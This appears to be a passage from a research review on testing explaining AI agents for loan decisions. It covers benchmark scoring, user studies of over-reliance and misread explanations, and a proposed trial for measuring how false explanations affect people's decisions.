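None of the work discussed here combines these parts in a conversation about a model whose rule the tester knows. The biggest gap is probably the lack of unanswerable questions. Someone would have to write them and get specialists to agree that no analysis of the model could answer them.

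The scoring also has to give credit for declining to answer. For example, an agent could earn one point for answering correctly, correcting a false premise, or declining an unanswerable question. It would earn nothing for declining a question that has an answer, and lose three points for each false or unsupported answer.

| Result | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|
| 60 answerable questions | 54 right, 6 wrong | 45 right, 13 declined, 2 wrong |
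| 20 false premises | 14 corrected, 6 accepted | 16 corrected, 3 declined, 1 accepted |
| 20 unanswerable questions | 5 declined, 15 answered | 18 declined, 2 answered |
| **Total score** | **73 − 81 = −8** | **79 − 15 = 64** |

A benchmark with only answerable questions and no penalties would rank Agent P above Agent Q, 90 percent to 75, even though P gave 27 false or unsupported answers and Q gave five. The tester should also report results for surprising rules separately.

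The test has to be fairly large. If an agent makes no mistakes on 300 independent questions, the tester can be 95 percent confident that its error rate on such questions is below about 1 percent. Lowering that bound to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 questions, again with no mistakes. Asking one question in four wordings, six times each, doesn't count as 24 independent questions, so testing 300 questions this way requires 7,200 conversations. Using a program to play the applicant makes that affordable, but the program may not ask questions the way real applicants do.

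Even a perfect score would apply only to models with planted rules, so the tester should repeat part of the test on the bank's real lending model. She doesn't know its rule, but she can change one item in an application, rerun the model and use the new decision as the correct answer, as Karvonen and colleagues did. This works for claims such as "a smaller loan would have been approved", but it can't fully check a claim about why the model refused the applicant, because several reasons may predict the same decisions on every application the tester tries.

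## What user studies show about understanding and reliance

People can misunderstand an explaining agent's true statements or act on its false ones. Benchmarks that check whether the statements are true don't measure how often this happens, so researchers have to study people using such agents. These studies measure several outcomes, and an agent can do well on one and badly on another.

| Outcome | How researchers measure it | What a good result leaves open |
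|---|---|---|
| Preference | Which interface would you rather use? | Whether its answers are true |
| Felt understanding | Do you feel you understand the system? | Whether the person does |
| Tested understanding of the model | The person predicts the model's decision on a new application | Whether she would notice a bad decision |
| Tested understanding of the explanation | The person says which conclusions a chart supports | Whether the chart is right about the model |
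| Decision accuracy | How often the person's final decision is right | Whether she follows advice too much or too little |
| Over-reliance | How often the person follows wrong advice | Whether she also rejects good advice |

The first two come from questionnaires, and the other four from tasks with right answers.

### Finding answers faster than with a dashboard

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a popular open-source dashboard that offers similar analyses through tabs and menus. They recruited 45 healthcare workers, nearly all without machine-learning experience, and 13 machine-learning professionals. Each person answered ten multiple-choice questions about a model that predicts diabetes, five with each interface, and could reply "Could not determine". One question was whether glucose mattered more than age to the prediction for a particular patient.

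| Result | Healthcare workers, dashboard | Healthcare workers, TalkToModel | Professionals, dashboard | Professionals, TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered (%) | 74.7 | 86.2 | 73.8 | 93.9 |
| Correct, of those answered (%) | 66.1 | 91.8 | 62.5 | 100 |
| Correct, of all questions (%) | 49 | 79 | 46 | 94 |

The last row multiplies the first two. The median time per question also fell from 159 seconds to 76. More than 80 percent of each group found TalkToModel easier to use. The professionals correctly answered every question they completed with it, but only 54 percent of them said they would be more likely to use it than the dashboard. One said they would rather look at the data themselves.

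These large differences mostly show how easily people can find a result. Almost half of the mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions about the top inputs for one patient, whose answers took several steps to look up. Participants had the tool in front of them throughout and could copy its answer. The study didn't test whether they could predict the model's behaviour afterwards or require them to decide whether to accept a diagnosis. TalkToModel also words its answers with templates, so the result is weak evidence about agents that write their own.

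### Following advice that is wrong

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people acted as loan officers. Each person reviewed ten applications, each with eleven inputs such as income and credit history, and decided whether the applicant was creditworthy. They then saw a model's advice and could change their decision. The researchers chose the applications so that the advice was right for seven of the ten.

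One group saw only the advice. A second could also open a dashboard with five explanation tools, including SHAP and a counterfactual search. A third got the same explanations from a chatbot operated with buttons, and a fourth used a version of this chatbot that also compared the explanations with the three inputs the participant had named as most important. The fifth could type any question to an agent based on GPT-4, which ran the tools and explained the results.

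To measure over-reliance, the researchers looked at cases where a participant's first decision was right and the advice was wrong. Correct self-reliance is the share of these cases in which the participant kept the right decision:

$$\text{correct self-reliance} = \frac{\text{right first decisions kept}}{\text{right first decisions followed by wrong advice}}$$

A participant who decides two applications correctly, then sees wrong advice on both and keeps her decision on one, scores 0.5. A matching measure, correct AI reliance, is the share of cases with a wrong first decision and correct advice in which the participant switched.

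| What participants had besides the advice | Accuracy | Correct AI reliance | Correct self-reliance | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 22 |
| Dashboard | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 34 |
| Chatbot with buttons | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 52 |
| Chatbot that compares reasons | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 45 |
| GPT-4 agent | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 62 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People with explanations tended to accept more good advice, but they also abandoned more of their own correct decisions, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Following the advice every time would have given an accuracy of 0.70, better than any group achieved, so relying more on the model wasn't a mistake in itself. But explanations didn't help people see which advice to reject, and an applicant whom the model wrongly marks as a bad risk depends on the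 loan officer to notice the error.

Users of the GPT-4 agent had the lowest correct self-reliance. Their rate was significantly lower than that of the dashboard's users, but not significantly lower than the rates for the two simpler chatbots. They didn't report more trust in the system than the other groups that received explanations, so a trust questionnaire would not have revealed the problem.

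They also scored significantly worse on a measure of how well they understood the inputs. The measure compares the three inputs that a participant said mattered most to their own decision with the model's SHAP ranking. This is an odd test of understanding, because someone who understands the model perfectly but disagrees with it gets a low score. Participants with higher scores tended to make more accurate decisions but also to show lower self-reliance. The measure probably partly reflects how far participants had adopted the model's reasons as their own.

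The 0.11 should be interpreted cautiously for several reasons. He and colleagues added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up after preregistering the study, so people weren't randomly assigned to it alongside the other groups. Only three pieces of advice were wrong, so each person's score rests on three decisions at most. Participants had signed up for a task of about 30 minutes, and some may have accepted the advice after an hour just to finish. They could also ask the agent whether an applicant was creditworthy, and if it repeated the model's wrong prediction, they received the same bad advice twice.

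GPT-4 is also several generations old. A current agent would probably describe the tools' results more accurately, but that might not reduce over-reliance, since a correct account of why the model made a bad prediction can still be persuasive. The fall from 0.57 to 0.29 with the dashboard is more reliable because it comes from the preregistered part of the study and didn't involve a language model.

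### Reading more into a chart than it contains

An applicant can also misread a correct explanation. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. The interviewers showed them the case of Alex, whose request for a higher credit limit had scored 31 out of 100 when he needed 50. Participants saw an attribution chart, a counterfactual explanation and a set of ICE curves, one at a time. For each, they had to say which three inputs mattered most, whether a given input had helped or hurt his score, what would happen if that input increased, and what Alex could change to reach 50.

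None of the three explanations contains the answers to all four questions. Participants generally read each explanation correctly, but when it didn't contain the answer, they rarely said so and instead made up a rule for finding it. Four used an input's attribution to predict what would happen if the input increased. Seven assumed that the inputs in the counterfactual explanation were the most important. All nine ranked the inputs by the shape or size of their ICE curves, although an input can have a steep curve and still contribute almost nothing to Alex's score if his value for that input is close to average.

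Showing all three explanations together didn't reliably correct these mistakes. One participant ranked the inputs from the ICE curves, saw that the attribution chart seemed to agree, and concluded that this was a valid way to read the curves. An ordinary chatbot that answered each question with the right tool didn't reliably help either. After reading about attributions, one participant still insisted on using the ICE curves to rank the inputs, because nobody had explained why that doesn't work.

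The researchers therefore built an agent that addresses the mistake before it answers the question:

1. It identifies what the user wants to know.
2. It checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer that, using written notes on each tool's purpose, method and limits.
3. If not, it tells the user why. For example, it might explain that an ICE curve changes one input at a time and so can't rank the inputs.
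4. It runs a tool that can answer the question and explains why this one is suitable.

A study tested this agent, the Explanation Navigator, on 316 people. Each participant saw either attribution charts or ICE curves for two sample applicants. A third looked only at the charts, a third also used a chatbot that stopped after the third step, and a third used the full Navigator. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbots, which were based on GPT-5.1. The charts did not contain the answers to six questions, so the correct reply to those was "cannot tell from this explanation".

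| Questions answered correctly (%) | Charts only | Chatbot that states limits | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions, all ten questions | 49.3 | 61.5 | 76.0 |
| Attributions, answer in the chart | 67.6 | 79.2 | 80.4 |
| Attributions, answer not in the chart | 28.7 | 49.7 | 65.7 |
| ICE curves, all ten questions | 40.1 | 49.2 | 72.0 |
| ICE curves, answer not in the chart | 16.4 | 34.3 | 60.6 |

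(The paper's totals for attributions don't quite match its separate figures, which imply 44.3 percent for charts only and 71.6 percent for the Navigator. The gain is about 27 points either way.)

The Navigator's users apparently learned to tell which questions the chart could answer. They could have improved just by replying "cannot tell" more often, especially as their instructions encouraged them to ask about the chart's limits. Giving that reply to every question would score 60 percent, more than people who saw only the charts scored. But the Navigator's users also did better on the questions that the chart did answer, where replying "cannot tell" indiscriminately would have lowered their scores.

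It's less clear how much of the gain comes from the four steps. Chatbot users spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the others, and had to ask at least five questions about each sample applicant. The extra time and attention might have helped even with a worse chatbot. Xuan and colleagues left out an ordinary chatbot because it had failed in the interviews, but that evidence comes from nine people. The comparison between the two chatbots is fairer, since their users spent almost the same time. On questions whose answer wasn't in the chart, users of the full Navigator scored 16 points higher for attributions and 26 points higher for ICE curves than users of the other chatbot. Giving people the answer they wanted therefore seems to help them remember why the first chart didn't have it.

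People did not notice much of this improvement. The Navigator's users didn't find the charts significantly easier to understand than the other groups did. People who used the chatbot that only stated limits understood the attribution chart better than people who had no chatbot, but rated the same chart as less detailed. A company that chose between these designs based on customers' ratings of detail might therefore have rejected the one that improved their understanding more.

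The Navigator failed to pick a suitable tool for 17 of 100 sampled user questions. Its users still drew an unsupported conclusion in more than a third of the cases where the chart didn't contain the answer. Participants weren't asked to make a decision, so the study doesn't show whether people who understand a chart's limits are any better at rejecting bad advice.

### What listeners like and what is correct

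Two smaller studies from 2025 suggest that people with less experience are less likely to check an agent. For *Show Me How*, Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert (2025) built a chatbot on GPT-4 Turbo that discusses with users how a patient could lower a predicted risk of heart disease. It takes its suggestions from a counterfactual search and limits them to things the patient can change. Thirty-four people used it for three tasks, and 82 to 94 percent completed each one.

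About 65 percent of participants who had used chatbots before compared the chatbot's advice with the charts on the screen, but only about 29 percent of novices did. Novices also scored lower on the tasks, yet trusted the chatbot about as much. The researchers suspect that novices relied on it too much, but they didn't measure this directly, and they found no hallucinations that a careful user could have caught. Because the study had no comparison group, it also can't show that the chatbot worked better than the charts alone.

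The explanations in the other study did contain errors. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025) took 20 questions that people had asked an explaining agent about loans and diabetes. Nine experts and eleven laypeople compared the agent's original template answer to each question with one by an OpenAI language model, and scored both from 1 to 5.

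| Average score | Experts, template | Experts, language model | Laypeople, template | Laypeople, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, all answers | 2.94 | 4.19 | 2.49 | 3.94 |
| Factual correctness, all answers | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| Factual correctness, SHAP answers | 4.55 | 2.35 | 3.91 | 3.29 |

The language model made its most serious errors with SHAP. The designers had flipped the chart so that positive bars always pointed towards the good outcome. They told the model this, but it sometimes went back to the usual reading and reversed the effects. Experts scored these answers very low. Laypeople scored them only somewhat lower than the templates, a difference that could be due to chance, and still preferred them overall.

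The SHAP results rest on only five questions and 20 expert ratings of the answers, and technical faults hid the SHAP chart from some participants. More importantly, the raters barely agreed about correctness. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, even the three most consistent experts reached only 0.02 across all answers and 0.30 for SHAP. If experts with the evidence in front of them can't agree on whether an explanation is correct, a bank shouldn't count on its customers to catch the errors.

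### When researchers plant the errors

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested directly whether people notice false explanations. They showed 200 people a simulated AI that sorted wavy lines into two classes. Coloured highlighting was meant to show which part of each line had determined the class. It was exactly right for one group, but for the others it overlapped with the true part by only 85, 70 or 55 percent. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the AI's decision on 20 more without feedback.

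People given explanations that were 70 or 55 percent correct predicted the decisions worse than people given fully correct ones. These two groups did about equally badly, and the comparison between 85 and 100 percent was inconclusive. So small inaccuracies may do little harm, while larger ones prevent some people from working out the rule. But even with fully correct explanations, only some participants did much better than chance.

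Participants' ratings of their understanding matched their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. With flawed explanations, people who felt they understood the AI were no more likely to predict it well. If this carries over to loans, an applicant's feeling that she understands is useful only when the explanation is accurate, and she can't check whether it is. Some participants also predicted the AI well but described the wrong pattern when the researchers asked what it had used, so a test of understanding should ask for both a prediction and a description.

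In earlier experiments with planted errors, people could see the evidence for themselves. Baer and colleagues describe one in which wrong explanations made people, especially non-experts, worse at identifying birds, and another in which people remained worse at classifying buildings after the AI was removed. A loan applicant can't inspect the model directly, so she would probably find errors harder to detect.

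*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used problems chosen so that participants couldn't check the answers. The 125 participants had a high-school education and were given science and maths problems from a very hard university entrance exam, with answers by DeepSeek-R1. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. Any argument for a wrong answer must contain a mistake, so participants were reading false explanations half the time. The last column is calculated from the paper's figures for accuracy and for accepted right answers.

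| What participants saw with the answer | Judged correctly (%) | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.8 | 60.9 | 53 |
| An argument for the answer | 58.3 | 75.0 | 58 |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 56.2 | 64.6 | 52 |
| The model's full reasoning | 60.4 | 76.0 | 55 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 60.4 | 67.7 | 47 |

The data only weakly support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell the difference. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so a gap of five or six points could easily be chance. The full reasoning led to just as many correct judgments as the two-sided arguments. The group with no explanation did worst on the paper's main measure, the share of accepted answers that are wrong.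 The table does show that nothing helped much, since guessing would get 50 percent of judgments right.

Two-sided arguments are still worth trying. An explaining agent could list what counted for the applicant as well as what counted against her, which would also make the language model less likely to present every input as a reason for the refusal. But the model may be less reliable on one side than the other, and a reader can't tell an invented counterargument from a real one.

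Showing people evidence they can check may work better than giving them arguments. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three aids for checking data that an AI had extracted from documents: the full source text, the relevant passages from it, and a language model's explanation. People who got the explanation worked quickly but were less likely to detect errors. *Show me the evidence* (2026) tested explanations that picked out parts of the evidence for a factual claim and related them to the AI's verdict. People followed incorrect advice no more often with these explanations than without any, perhaps because they could see where the evidence didn't fit the verdict. The paper warns that an explanation could still mislead people with evidence chosen to support one side.

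This suggests that an agent that runs tools should show the applicant the value −0.075 next to the sentence about her income. She could then catch a reversed sign, but not a misleading tool or an omitted input.

People may also overlook faults in the model itself. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) tests whether 83 people would notice discrimination by a model that made decisions about bar exam candidates, or gaps in the explanation they were given. One group saw a candidate's profile, the decision and basic information about the model's origin. Others also saw extra material such as accuracy statistics. As the title indicates, the researchers conclude that the extra material led people to give the model unjustified support. Even a correct accuracy figure can distract people from considering who is affected by the model's errors.

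### A trial that would test reliability

In these studies, the researchers varied the quality of either the advice or the explanation, or let both change together. The study by He and colleagues gave people wrong advice without planting errors in the explanations. Baer and colleagues planted errors in explanations but gave no advice. In the study by Palod and colleagues, every wrong answer came with a faulty argument for it. To measure what a false explanation adds to the effect of wrong advice, a trial has to vary the quality of each separately.

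| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The explanation is correct** | How often do people follow good advice? | Does knowing the model's real reason help them reject it? |
| **The explanation is corrupted** | Does a false reason make them reject good advice? | Does a plausible false reason make them accept it? |

The trial could work like this:

1. As in the benchmark outlined earlier, the researchers train a lending model on a rule they have chosen. They select 16 applications, four for each cell of the table.
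2. They randomly assign participants to see the advice alone, the advice with a fixed chart, an ordinary tool-running chatbot, or a chatbot that also states each explanation's limits. Everyone gets the same time and the same warning that explanations can be wrong.
3. Participants decide on each application, see the advice and any explanation, then make a final decision. They can mark any statement they think is false.
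4. After a break, and without the agent, they predict the model's decisions on altered applications and describe its rule. They also answer questions that the explanations couldn't settle, with "cannot tell" as an option.

The researchers should corrupt some statements by reversing a sign in the text but leaving the chart correct, so a careful reader could catch the error by comparing the two. They should corrupt others by reversing the sign in the tool's output before the agent receives it. The chart and the agent's replies to follow-up questions will then repeat the mistake, and participants can notice it only if it conflicts with something else they know. Some of the false statements should match common beliefs about lending, because language models tend to produce errors of that kind. The researchers should also count how often participants mark true statements as false, since someone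 who distrusts everything would otherwise seem good at finding errors.

The last step addresses the main weakness of TalkToModel's study, which let people look up every answer. *CoAX* (2026) is a partial precedent. It had 335 participants predict an AI's decisions with and without the explanation in view, but it excluded another 165 people who failed a comprehension check. That's reasonable in a study of how people reason with charts, but a bank can't exclude applicants who find its charts confusing. This trial should therefore include such people and report their results separately.

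The trial also needs more people and more wrong advice than He and colleagues used, which was about 61 people per group and three pieces of wrong advice. Suppose people follow wrong advice 50 percent of the time with one chatbot and 40 percent of the time with another. To have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, the trial would need about 385 decisions per chatbot if the decisions were independent. But each person's decisions are correlated, because some people are more trusting than others. With a correlation of 0.2 and eight pieces of wrong advice per person, the number rises to about 920 decisions per chatbot, or 115 people per group.

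Language models could replace people in a pilot study, but not in the trial itself. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 read explanation narratives about forecasts of household electricity use. The narratives didn't improve the models' accuracy on any of five tasks, but they raised the models' stated confidence. People might respond the same way, but a language model's confidence rating is poor evidence of how a worried applicant would feel.

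Finally, participants in the trial described so far act as loan officers, who can overrule the model. Applicants can't, but they can decide what to change before they apply again. A second version should therefore have participants play refused applicants, talk to the agent and choose one change to their application. The researchers would then run the model on the changed application to see whether it approves the loan. They would measure over-reliance as the share of participants who choose a change that the agent wrongly said would work.
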